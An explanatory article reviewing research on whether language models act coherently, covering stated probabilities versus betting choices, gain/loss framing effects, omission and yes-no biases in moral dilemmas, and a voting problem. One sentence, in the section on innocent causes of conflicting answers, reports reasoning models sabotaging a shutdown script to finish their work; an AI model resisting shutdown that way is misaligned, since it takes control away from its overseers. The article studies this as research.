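# Do language models act coherently? Reworded choices, and stated beliefs that do not match actions

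## What it means for a model's answers and actions to be coherent

People increasingly use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to estimate probabilities, rank options and recommend actions. A model's answers and actions are coherent when they are consistent with each other, whether or not they are accurate. Someone who reads a model's estimate of a risk and then lets the model decide what to do about it is relying on the decision to be consistent with the estimate.

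Suppose a model puts the chance of some event at 60%, then declines a user's offer of a bet that wins two units if the event happens and loses one unit if it does not. Smolin and Wilder (2026) raise this case in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* and ask whether such a model has coherent beliefs at all.

### Why the refusal looks odd

Let p be the probability of the event and r the number of units that the bet wins for each unit at risk. On average the bet returns p × r − (1 − p) × 1. That is more than zero when p × (r + 1) is more than 1, so the bet is worth taking when

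p > 1/(r + 1).

The number on the right is the decision threshold, the probability above which an agent switches from one action to the other. With r = 2, it is 33.3%. The model's 60% is well above that, and by its own estimate the bet would gain 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 units on average. Smolin and Wilder also use bets that win 4, 9 and 19 units, with thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

The rule assumes an agent who cares only about the average number of units. Expected utility theory, the prevailing account of rational choice, also allows for agents who value units unequally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) defines a utility as a number for how much the agent values an outcome. A gamble is worth the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability: EU = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ). If each extra unit is worth less to the agent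 than the one before, the agent is risk averse and may rationally turn down a bet that is favourable on average. At 60%, refusing is rational if the two units the agent could win are worth less than two-thirds as much to it as the one unit it could lose, because 0.6 times the first value is then less than 0.4 times the second.

That is a lot of risk aversion. *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) proves that this kind of explanation fails when the stakes are modest, because an agent whose utility function makes it wary of small bets must also be absurdly wary of large ones. Suppose an agent would refuse the bet here at 60% however rich it was. The first two units won are then worth less than 2/3 of the unit at risk. Since extra units never become more valuable, each later pair is worth less than a third of the pair before it. The series 2/3 + 2/9 + 2/27 + … adds up to 1, so all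 the units the agent could win are together worth less than the one it could lose. It would therefore refuse a fair coin toss between losing one unit and winning any sum, however large.

Risk aversion may still partly excuse a model that refuses a bet its stated probability favors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory covers all rational preferences, and some rival theories allow more room for it. Smolin and Wilder's prompts also ask whether the model would *recommend* a bet that pays in points, so it is unclear whose risk tolerance should count, or what a point is worth. They take no position on whether extra reluctance to bet is irrational. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence of incoherence. It would be much harder to excuse a model that gave the event 60% and then bet against it at the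 same odds, because risk aversion can justify declining a bet but not taking the worse side of it.

### Rewording, and acting against a stated belief

One of the two kinds of failure researchers look for is a framing effect, a change of decision caused by describing the same options and outcomes in different words. Smolin and Wilder build their reworded problems from the threshold rule. One prompt tells the model to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%. Another asks for the same decision but sets the cost of missing a case at twice the cost of screening a healthy patient. Screening then has the lower expected cost when p × 2 > (1 − p) × 1, which gives the same 33.3% threshold. A further version offers a two-to-one bet that the patient has the disease. A risk-neutral agent with one estimate for the patient would answer all of these prompts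 alike. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) warns that a model may also respond differently to the same words in a different order.

The other failure is an action that does not fit what the model has stated, and the refused bet may be an example. To check for this failure, researchers compare a stated probability, the number a model gives when asked how likely something is, with a decision that should depend on it.

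A model's stated values can be compared with its choices in the same way. A stated preference is what a model says it values or would choose when asked in general terms, while a revealed preference is what its choices show it favours. Economists use "revealed" in a strict sense. As Andrews explains, a buyer who takes one basket of goods when another would have cost no more has revealed a preference for the basket taken. A series of such choices can be contradictory, as when a buyer's purchases reveal a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A.

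It is less clear what counts as a choice for a language model. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) describes earlier work that compared "word-based" questions, which ask for the model's opinion, with "deed-based" ones, which ask what action it will take. But the answer to a deed-based question may be only text, with no action following it. Some studies treat such an answer as a revealed preference, while others require a choice with consequences, so two papers can both use the term "revealed preference" but measure rather different things.

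### Coherence, accuracy and calibration

Imagine a forecaster in a desert town where it never rains. Every morning she puts the chance of rain at 90% and the chance of a dry day at 10%. She carries an umbrella, and she will pay up to 90 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if it rains. She is wrong every day, but she is coherent, because her probabilities add up to 100% and her actions follow from them.

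She is also badly calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often things happen. For example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance occur. Good calibration doesn't guarantee coherence either.

Suppose that in a second town it rains on three days in ten. When asked about rain, the forecaster always answers 30%. When asked whether the day will be *dry*, he consults an infallible radar and answers 0% or 100%. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated. But on a wet day he gives rain 30% and dry weather 0%, so a customer who bought a one-dollar ticket on each at his prices would pay 30 cents and collect a dollar regardless of the weather. Andrews draws the same distinction for language models, which can be well calibrated on many events but incoherent, or coherent but poorly calibrated.

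A researcher can check coherence from the model's answers alone, whereas checking calibration requires knowing how things turned out. Coherence tests therefore work on invented cases and on questions that nobody can answer yet. But passing them implies nothing about the quality of the model's beliefs or aims. Andrews cautions that a model might satisfy every axiom of rational choice even if both were terrible.

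*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sincere from insincere statements of belief. A decision maker can hold inaccurate beliefs "in good faith" and act on them, whereas a language model might state probabilities that have little to do with whatever governs its decisions, for instance because later training has taught it to state distorted ones. Checking the stated probabilities against the facts would not show which is happening.

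A good record on ordinary tests does not rule out the problem either. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that even models with high accuracy or good calibration often bet against their own estimates. Those models are now more than a generation old, and the prompts for some of the estimates left no room for written reasoning.

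### How researchers put the question to a model

A model works from the text in its context window, and a new window doesn't include earlier questions. Yamin and colleagues therefore ask for a probability in one window and for a decision about the same patient in another. In experiments on people, stating a belief can bias the choice that follows. A model that could read its earlier answer of "60%" might likewise adjust its decision to fit that number.

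Separate windows prevent that, but they also create two instances, since an instance is a model together with the particular text in its context window, not the trained weights alone. If the probability from one does not fit the decision from the other, each may have acted sensibly on a different view of the case. Smolin and Wilder's results support this concern. When they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, the probabilities the models then gave depended a good deal on which piece of reasoning they had written.

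Chance also affects a model's answers. A model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the software then draws one. At a temperature setting of zero, the software always picks the most likely one, while at higher temperatures the same prompt can produce different answers. Smolin and Wilder run everything at a temperature of 1. Because a single answer at higher temperatures is only one draw, many researchers repeat the question in new conversations. Yamin and colleagues sample 200 cases from each of their medical datasets, with five repetitions, and Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, collect 20 answers to every question.

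Researchers can offer a model the same bet many times and measure how often it accepts. A perfectly consistent model would always accept when its stated probability is above its threshold and never when it is below. If the model is less consistent, researchers can still check whether it accepts more often as its stated probability rises. They can't run this test as cleanly on people, because people remember having heard the question before.

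Most of these experiments use a forced choice, a question that allows only the listed options. For example, Smolin and Wilder's betting prompt requires the model to answer with an exact copy of either "Accept the bet" or "Decline the bet". This makes the answers easy to count, but a model with no view either way must still pick one. Yamin and colleagues also let the model decline to diagnose, and Graham and colleagues ask open-ended questions. The format can affect the result, since *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* reports earlier findings that models answer the same question differently in open-ended and multiple-choice form.

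Experiments also differ in whether the model may reason before answering. Smolin and Wilder's prompts all include the instruction "Provide your reasoning first." In one of their methods, Pal and colleagues allow only a T or an F and calculate a probability from the scores that the model assigns to the possible next characters. The experimenter infers this belief instead of asking the model to state a probability. Pal and colleagues also ask some models for a number directly because, as they acknowledge, researchers have not agreed on a best method.

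Reasoning models are trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Experimenters can adjust how much reasoning some of these models do, and Yamin and colleagues run GPT-5 at both its high and minimal settings. A one-letter reply leaves no space to work out 1/(r + 1), so a failure could be an error that a few lines of arithmetic would have corrected. Without further testing, evidence from models that had to answer immediately should not count against models that can reason first.

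### Conflicting answers with innocent causes

A model may give different answers to the same question without anything being wrong with it. The question may be ambiguous. Graham and colleagues recall an experiment in which reasoning models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their work, and a later one in which most of this resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. The model may also be indifferent between two options, so that either choice is consistent. When researchers added a neutral option to forced choices about which country's citizens to save, GPT-4o took it in every comparison. Finally, the answers may differ because of random sampling, and *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) also cites nondeterminism in the computation itself.

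Some studies use tests to separate such noise from real contradiction, but many earlier ones do not. The evidence therefore needs to show how large and how systematic the failures are: whether they push decisions in a predictable direction, persist when the model has room to reason, and appear in the strongest models as well as the weak ones.

We also have to settle whether incoherence should stop us from attributing beliefs to a model at all. On one philosophical view, interpretationism, a system has the beliefs and desires that best predict its actions, assuming it is rational, so a severely incoherent model would have no beliefs to attribute. Smolin and Wilder point out that much of AI safety already assumes that models have beliefs. To deceive someone is to mislead them knowingly, so accusing a model of deception makes sense only if the model believes something.

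## Experiments that describe the same gamble as a gain or as a loss

Risk aversion can justify turning down a favourable bet, but it can't justify choosing the safe option when a choice is described one way and the gamble when the same choice is described another way, because an attitude to risk doesn't depend on wording. Psychologists have studied this kind of reversal in people for decades, and experiments on language models often use their best-known example.

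### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked university students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between Program A, which would save 200 people, and Program B, which had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most of the group (72%) chose A.

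Another 155 students read the same story, but their options mentioned deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C, the sure option.

A and C are the same program, since in both 200 people live and 400 die. B and D are the same gamble, which also saves 200 people on average (1/3 × 600 = 200). Let u(n) be the utility of n survivors. In both versions, an agent that follows expected utility theory compares u(200) with 1/3 × u(600) + 2/3 × u(0). It may favour either program or be indifferent, but changing the wording from "saved" to "die" doesn't change its preference.

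Tversky and Kahneman explain the switch with prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each further unit in either direction matters less than the one before. As an illustration, let the square root of the number of lives saved or lost stand for how much they matter. If the reference point is everyone dying, the sure option counts as a gain of √200 ≈ 14 and the gamble as a gain of 1/3 × √600 ≈ 8, so people take the sure option. If the reference point is everyone living, the sure option counts as a loss of √400 = 20 and the gamble as a loss of 2/3 × √600 ≈ 16, so they gamble. The full theory also replaces each probability with a decision weight. Later experiments and a 1998 meta-analysis confirmed the effect in people, although its size depends on the design of the task.

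The argument that these choices are incoherent assumes that people read "200 people will be saved" as "exactly 200". In ordinary speech a number often means "at least", as when someone with $50 in her purse says she has $20 for a taxi. On that reading, at least 200 people are saved under Program A, which is as good as the gamble's average or better, and at least 400 die under Program C, which is as bad as the gamble's average or worse. Choosing A in one version and D in the other would then make sense. The original wording allows this reading because A mentions only the people saved and C only the people who die, while the two gambles account for all 600. An experimenter can rule it out by writing "exactly 200", or by also stating what happens to the other 400.

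### Reasoning models and conversational models

The early results on language models come from systems that are long out of date. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) cite two of these results in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. Binz and Schulz (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the classic short scenarios and found a framing effect, reported in *Using Cognitive Psychology to Understand GPT-3*. Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) found several biases, including framing effects, and tested ways to reduce them in *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*.

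Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, cover far more models. They tested 20, of which seven were commercial systems, mostly from 2025. The rest were open models from the Qwen and Olmo families, including six checkpoints that Olmo's developers had saved partway through training. They also gave the same gambles to 360 people in the United States. Every question came from one of three pairs:

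- a 33% chance of 100 or a 34% chance of 96, worth 33 and 32.64 on average;
- an 80% chance of 5,000 or a certain 3,500, worth 4,000 and 3,500;
- a 10% chance of 7 or a 20% chance of 4, worth 0.7 and 0.8.

In the loss version, the player loses these amounts instead of winning them. Ge and colleagues also swapped the order of the options and asked for the choice alone, the choice with one sentence of explanation, or the choice with a brief mathematical explanation. They asked each model each question ten times.

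The commercial models fell into two groups. The reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose much like an imaginary player who always takes the higher average payoff, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Ge and colleagues call conversational models, had correlations below 0.5 with that player. The conversational models' choices changed with the order of the options, the switch from gains to losses and the request for an explanation, while the reasoning models' choices hardly changed. The experimenters were surprised that the people in the study were also less sensitive to the switch from gains to losses than the conversational models were.

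That last comparison needs care, because these gambles differ from the disease problem in an important way. Saving 200 of 600 people and letting 400 die are the same outcome, but winning 100 and losing 100 are not. Ge and colleagues therefore score consistency as

1 − the average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|,

where p(gain) and p(loss) are the shares of runs in which the model picks a particular option in each version. To get full marks, a model has to *reverse* its choice. This is right for a player who looks only at averages, since the 80% chance of 5,000 is the better option when winning and the worse one when losing. But a cautious player could coherently take the certain 3,500 both times, and would score zero on that pair. A player who takes the certain gain and then gambles to avoid the certain loss would get full marks, even though this is the very pattern that produces the framing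 effect in the disease problem. So people may look steadier than conversational models here partly because the score rewards a human habit.

The conversational models also changed their choices when the same two options came in a different order, so this score isn't the only evidence that the two groups of models differ. Training seems to matter more than size. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaves like the conversational models, but a version of it trained for mathematics behaves like the reasoning models. Ge and colleagues saw the same split within Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B, and they conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is a key difference.

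Asking a conversational model to explain its choices was a poor substitute. Requesting a one-sentence explanation usually led it to choose the option with the higher average payoff more often, but requesting a mathematical explanation often undid some of that improvement. The prompt asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, so a model could choose first and justify it afterwards. Ge and colleagues did not test whether explaining first would have helped.

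They also fitted a version of prospect theory to each model's answers. In it, the probability of choosing A over B is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B)))),

where u is the fitted value of an option and β measures how decisively the model follows that value. A β near zero amounts to a coin toss. For GPT-4.1 the fit gave a β of 205 for gains and 0.01 for losses, so its choices between losses looked random. A model that always picked the first option listed would look the same, because the formula takes no account of order. The three commercial reasoning models had values above 700 for both gains and losses. Ge and colleagues advise against treating the fitted numbers as precise estimates.

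The "DH" in the paper's title stands for description and history. People often choose differently when they learn the odds from experience instead of reading them, so Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs for each option. All seven commercial models then chose less like the player who takes the higher average payoff. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and very large for the conversational models. Even the reasoning versions of the open models mostly shifted a lot. People, by contrast, chose *more* like that player when they saw histories. GPT-4.1's fitted values swapped, to 0.01 for gains and 39 for losses, which makes it hard to conclude that the model has any settled attitude to losses.

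Some of this shift may be reasonable, because a short history rarely matches the odds exactly. In the paper's example, a 70% chance of $100 becomes 15 wins in 20 tries. When two options are as close as 33 and 32.64, an unlucky sample can easily make the worse one look better. But sampling error can't explain why the conversational models shifted so much more than the commercial reasoning models, since all of them faced it.

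### Six models that could read more before choosing

Chandramouli and Gernand returned to describing a single outcome in different ways. Each of their four scenarios puts 600 units at risk: people in an outbreak, thousands of dollars in a reserve fund, pieces of town equipment in a storm, or hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option keeps a third of them for certain, and the risky option keeps either everything or nothing. The chance of keeping everything is one in three for the outbreak and the storm, and between 10% and 50% for the fund and the wildfire. Each scenario also has a mirrored version that gives the same facts in the opposite wording, so that a difference between topics can't be mistaken for an effect of wording.

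The models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick, all from 2024 or 2025. They made 11,519 choices, each in a new conversation. None could reason before answering, because the prompt required a single letter and the experimenters had switched off Gemini's thinking step.

In some runs the model chose straight away. In others it could first read some of seven information cards, with a limit of two, three or four. Each card covered a subject such as cost, timing, reliability or the worst case, and had a line about both options. The models nearly always opened as many cards as they were allowed. The table gives the wording gap, which is the percentage of safe choices under gain wording minus the percentage under loss wording.

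| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

Without cards, every model was much more willing to gamble when the wording was about losses, as people are in the disease problem. The gap appeared in both the original and the mirrored scenarios, so it did not depend on the topic. When Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased the original scenarios but kept the numbers and the gain or loss wording, the size of the no-card gap still varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

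GPT-4.1 chose the safe option every time under gain wording, with or without cards. Under loss wording, its safe choices rose from 38% with no cards to 89% with two and 96% with four, leaving a 4-point gap between the wordings. The 95% confidence interval for that gap, 0.3 to 9.4 points, is just inside the 10-point limit that Chandramouli and Gernand had set for a gap too small to matter much in practice. The only other result with cards that met this standard was Qwen3's with two.

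GPT-4o-mini improved with two cards but got worse with four. Under loss wording, it chose the safe option 23% of the time with no cards, 60% with two and 34% with four. Under gain wording, its safe choices rose from 83% with no cards to 100% with four. Four cards therefore raised safe choices under both wordings, but more under gain wording, so the gap between the two grew from 60 points to 66.

### Whether the cards made the models more coherent

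The gap can shrink even if a model remains just as sensitive to wording, because the cards mostly count against the gamble. They add delays, extra side effects and wider damage if it fails, and only the card on benefits favours it. The models mainly opened the cards on reliability and the worst case, which restate the gamble's risks. Under gain wording, GPT-4.1 was already choosing the safe option every time, so information favouring that option could only increase its safe choices under loss wording, which would narrow the gap.

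For Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the gap fell from 27 points to 7 with four cards. Chandramouli and Gernand also estimated how much the loss wording changed the odds of a safe choice, which is a better measure when the percentages are close to 100. Loss wording cut those odds to about an eighth, both with no cards and with four. For GPT-4.1, the estimated effect on the odds was weaker with four cards but did not disappear.

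The prompt also changed. With no cards, a model answered in one step, but with cards it first named the ones it wanted and then chose in a second step. This change in format may partly explain why GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 11. The format was the same with two cards as with four, and between them GPT-4.1's gap fell by another 7 points while GPT-4o-mini's rose by 30. Those changes could still reflect which cards the models opened rather than how many.

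GPT-4.1's remaining gap came almost entirely from one scenario, the outbreak. With cards, it chose the safe option in all 90 runs about people saved but in only 66 of 90 about people dying. In the other scenarios its gap was at most 1 point. The outbreak closely resembles the disease problem, which textbooks and articles have repeated for over forty years, so GPT-4.1 may have learned the usual human answers from its training data. Chandramouli and Gernand suggest the explicit mention of deaths as another possible cause, but they tested neither explanation. Leaving out the outbreak wouldn't entirely remove the worry about training data, because the other three scenarios also put 600 units at risk and offer a safe option that saves a third of them.

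The two outbreak wordings may not be equivalent. Tversky and Kahneman's disease was expected to *kill* 600 people, but this outbreak is expected to "affect" them. In the gain version, the people the safe program doesn't save might only fall ill, while in the loss version 400 people die. GPT-4.1 gave 24 fewer cautious answers in the loss version, which could be a sensible response to a worse outcome.

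The reserve fund is a cleaner case, since money that the organisation doesn't keep is money it loses. With cards, GPT-4o-mini chose the safe option in all 90 runs when the prompt spoke of preserving $200,000, and in only 19 of 90 when it spoke of losing $400,000. The "at least" reading can't easily explain this. The worst-case card spells out that the safe option loses $400,000, and across all scenarios GPT-4o-mini opened that card in between 71% and 95% of its runs, depending on the limit. (One paraphrase of the outbreak also promises to save "exactly 200 people", but Chandramouli and Gernand give no separate result for it.)

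Indifference is not a good explanation for GPT-4o-mini's 79-point swing with the cards open either. It could explain some of the gaps in the no-card runs, where the options were closely matched and the wording might have broken the tie. With the cards open, the two options for the fund are no longer closely matched, because most of the added details favour the safe one.

### The students

Chandramouli and Gernand also ran the experiment on 198 students at Penn State, who made 792 decisions. When students had opened no cards or only one, they chose the safe option in 69% of gain-worded decisions and 49% of loss-worded ones, a difference of 19 points before rounding. When they had opened four cards, the difference was 6 points, with an interval from −6 to 17, so it is unclear from these data whether any difference remained.

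The students' part of the experiment doesn't support the conclusion that reading more helped them. They saw only the original scenarios, always in the same order. The outbreak and the fund came first, always in gain wording, and the storm and the wildfire came last, always in loss wording. Any difference between their answers to the two wordings might therefore come from the topic, or from tiredness by the end of the survey.

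The students also chose how many cards to open. They opened all four in 54% of the gain-worded decisions but only 34% of the loss-worded ones, which came later, so the decisions made after four cards differ from those made after one or none in much more than what the students had read. Counting every decision, regardless of how many cards were opened, avoids that problem. By that count, the students chose the safe option in 67% of gain-worded decisions and 56% of loss-worded ones. Topic and order also differed between the two wordings, so the 11-point difference can't be attributed to wording alone. The models also had to name all their cards before reading any, whereas a student could read one and then decide whether to open another.

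### The missing test of reasoning models

Chandramouli and Gernand left out reasoning models because Ge and colleagues had found them largely insensitive to framing. But the gambles in Ge and colleagues' study had different average payoffs, so a model that worked out the averages had a reason to choose one option over the other. In the disease problem the averages are equal, so a reasoning model that does the arithmetic correctly would need some other reason to choose between the two programs. Neither experiment shows whether such a model would notice that "200 saved" and "400 die" describe the same result and answer both versions alike, or would choose based on the wording.

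## Rewording advice, moral dilemmas and group votes

Even reasoning models can change their advice depending on whether a user mentions the chance of success or the chance of failure. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 240 scenarios about health, money, education or careers, and legal or consumer disputes. In one, a user is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The user mentions either a 60% chance that this will turn out well financially (the gain version) or a 40% chance that it won't (the loss version). Other versions of each scenario put the chance of success at 20%, 40% or 80%.

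The seven models, released between 2024 and 2026, were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-VL-235B, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", rate the risk from 1 to 5, and then give a brief explanation. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, and Qwen3-VL also wrote out its reasoning before answering.

The recommendation differed between the two wordings in 2,153 of 6,644 pairs (32.4%). The rate was 63% for GPT-4o-mini and between 22% and 33% for the other models, with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both at about 33%. But the recommendation switched between "yes" and "no" in only 42 pairs (0.6%), and all the other changes were to or from "uncertain".

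In 92% of the changes, the loss wording made the advice one step more cautious. The model went from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording in 1,301 pairs, and from "yes" to "uncertain" in another 681. This pattern could arise if the model says "yes" when a plan looks attractive enough, "no" when it looks bad enough, and "uncertain" in between. Making plans look slightly less attractive would then push many of them over one of those two boundaries but very few over both. The risk ratings are consistent with this explanation, since they were only 0.29 points higher on average under the loss wording.

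Random variation can't explain the changes. Zhang and colleagues reworded 32 of the scenarios in more conversational language and ran each prompt three times on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Answers to the same prompt disagreed 7% of the time, compared with 34% for answers to the gain and loss versions. The order of Gemini and Claude reversed, however. Gemini changed its recommendation in 14% of these conversational pairs and Claude in 32%, but Gemini had the higher rate on the full set.

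The difference in advice may still be reasonable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the scenarios do not fully specify what the user wants. Someone who mentions the 40% chance of failure may be more worried about failing than someone who mentions the 60% chance of success, and a good adviser would take that into account. An experimenter could test this by stating in both versions how much the user would mind losing the money, and checking whether the difference disappears.

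### Saying "no" and doing nothing

Suppose your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. Do you leave the call to help? Do you stay on the call rather than help? Both questions offer the same two options, so answering "no" to both is a contradiction. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* uses this example to explain *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). The researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, which are now about two years old or more.

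In their first study, Cheung and colleagues compared the models with 285 people, a representative sample of the US population, on 22 dilemmas. When a moral rule conflicted with the greater good, the models favoured doing nothing more often than people did, a tendency known as omission bias. The models showed the same bias in a second study, with 474 people. In that study, most of the models, unlike people, also leaned towards "no" however the question was worded. GPT-4o was the one exception, according to an earlier version of the paper. Both biases also appeared in a third study, which had 491 human participants and used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

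The fourth study compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause of the biases. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the version tuned for use as a chatbot had both biases. The pretrained version had neither. Centaur, a version that other researchers had tuned on about 10 million human answers from 160 psychology experiments, also had neither, which suggests that the biases come from chatbot training rather than from further training of any kind. But this evidence comes from one family of models, and a pretrained model that answered at random would also show no bias.

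A preference for doing nothing can be coherent. In a scenario from *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), a friend could put down a badly injured deer. In one version he is waiting for your instruction, and the question is whether you will tell him to do it. In the other he is about to do it, and the question is whether you will stop him. Answering "no" leaves the deer alive and suffering in the first version but leads to its death in the second. Lee and colleagues count answering "no" both times as omission bias.

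Someone who cares only about what happens to the deer can't coherently give those answers. But many moral views, especially deontological ones, which judge acts by duties as well as results, hold that causing a harm is worse than allowing it. Someone with such a view could coherently refuse both to order the killing and to interfere with it, because these are different choices rather than one choice reworded.

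The facts may also differ between two versions of a choice. Lee and colleagues describe a model that would let a scheduled operation go ahead but would not schedule it otherwise. They treat the patient's condition and the medical risks as identical in both cases. But the operation was presumably scheduled for a reason, and an adviser who knows little else could sensibly take the booking as a sign that a doctor thought it worthwhile.

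With those reservations, Lee and colleagues found large differences between the eight models they tested on 218 pairs of scenarios. The share of pairs with two "no" answers ranged from 55% for Gemma 3 12B to 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and in each family the larger model had the lower rate. For Llama 3.1, it fell from 49% with 8 billion parameters to 11% with 70 billion. Gemini's low figure understates its inconsistency, because the model answered "yes" to both questions in another 23% of pairs, which also leads to opposite outcomes. Llama 3.1 70B was the most consistent, favouring the same outcome in 84% of pairs.

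These rates overstate the problem for moral dilemmas in general, because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which a panel of five simulated philosophers disagreed. Averaged over the eight models, the rate of double "no" answers was about 30% on these scenarios but 17% on a random sample of all the scenarios they had prepared. "No" also always means doing nothing in this test, so the results can't separate a preference for inaction from a habit of saying "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found such a habit in models from an earlier generation, which leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing.

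### The yes-or-no problem in newer models

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The models gave 1.35 million answers to questions about 20 dilemmas, in 23 set-ups with different amounts of reasoning. Huang asked separately whether a model approved of a course of action and whether it opposed it. He also swapped the order of "yes" and "no", and in other runs replaced them with neutral labels such as A and B. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, had earlier found that just relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' judgments.

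Huang measures each bias as a difference between two probabilities, so the largest possible bias is 100 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning did worst on the usual comparison. It was 91 points less likely to endorse a course of action when endorsing it meant saying "yes" than when it meant saying "no". Huang attributes 70 of those points to the words "yes" and "no" and 21 to the order of the options.

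GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning looked almost consistent by the same measure, with a difference of 8 points that could have been chance. But with neutral labels, it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, leaning towards approving when asked if it approved and towards opposing when asked if it opposed, with a bias of 42 points. A biased model can look consistent on yes-or-no questions because a tendency to affirm can offset a tendency to avoid the word "yes".

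All 23 set-ups had at least one measurable bias, although Claude Opus 5's were all small at its maximum reasoning setting. Asking for reasoning changed the biases but didn't reliably remove them. Newer models therefore still show the contradictions that Cheung and colleagues found, but not all of these models lean towards "no".

The contradictions may also come more from the answer format than from the models' moral views. Huang had the models rate each course of action on numerical scales, using many different wordings, and the ratings were much more consistent than the yes-or-no answers. He also let the models state a decision in their own words and had a separate model classify it. Two families of classifying models agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had scored, and the decisions mostly matched the numerical ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87. So a model can contradict itself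 in yes-or-no answers and still have a fairly stable view of the dilemma.

### A vote where the losing side may die

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models a voting problem in two versions:

- **First version.** Every living human has to choose A or B. You live if you choose A. You die if you choose B and it gets less than half the votes.
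- **Second version.** If A gets more than half the votes, everyone who chose B dies. If B gets more than half, everyone lives.

Both versions add that everyone's vote will be made public. They then ask the model what it would choose if it were a living person, and tell it to reply with only a letter.

Each model answered each version 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the first version and 68.8% of answers to the second, or 4.5% and 76.5% if refusals and other unusable replies are excluded. B's share rose from 0% to 100% for the three Mistral models and from 0% to 85% for the seven Llama models. For the three DeepSeek models it rose only from 25% to 35%, which could be due to chance. Wang and Zhang identify the models only by family, so their results don't show whether newer models were more consistent. They also used a temperature of only 0.1, so repeating each version 20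 times added little evidence about each model.

Wang and Zhang describe the versions as logically equivalent. If the first version's rule applies to every voter, the outcomes are as follows:

| | A gets more than half | B gets more than half |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A | You live, but everyone who chose B dies | Everyone lives |
| You choose B | You die, along with everyone else who chose B | Everyone lives |

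The versions differ slightly. In the first, people who chose B survive an exact tie, while the second does not cover ties. With billions of voters, a tie is too unlikely to explain the result.

For someone who cares only about surviving, A is the better choice in both versions, because it is never worse than B and is better if B loses. Consistent self-interest therefore can't explain the switch to B. Someone who also cares about the other voters has a reason to choose B, but the first version never mentions that anyone else might die. A careful reader would work out that other people face the same rule, but a model that mistakenly overlooks this could switch its answer without changing its values.

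The first version also makes clear that every living human votes, including small children who can't understand the rules. Some of them would choose B by accident, which gives a caring voter more reason to choose B. But the models chose B much less often in that version.

Expectations about the other voters are more important. Let d be the chance that B loses even with your vote, q the chance that your vote decides the result, K the number of other B voters you would then save, and w the value you place on a stranger's life relative to your own. Choosing B costs you your life with probability d and saves K other people with probability q. For someone who weighs these averages, B is the better choice when

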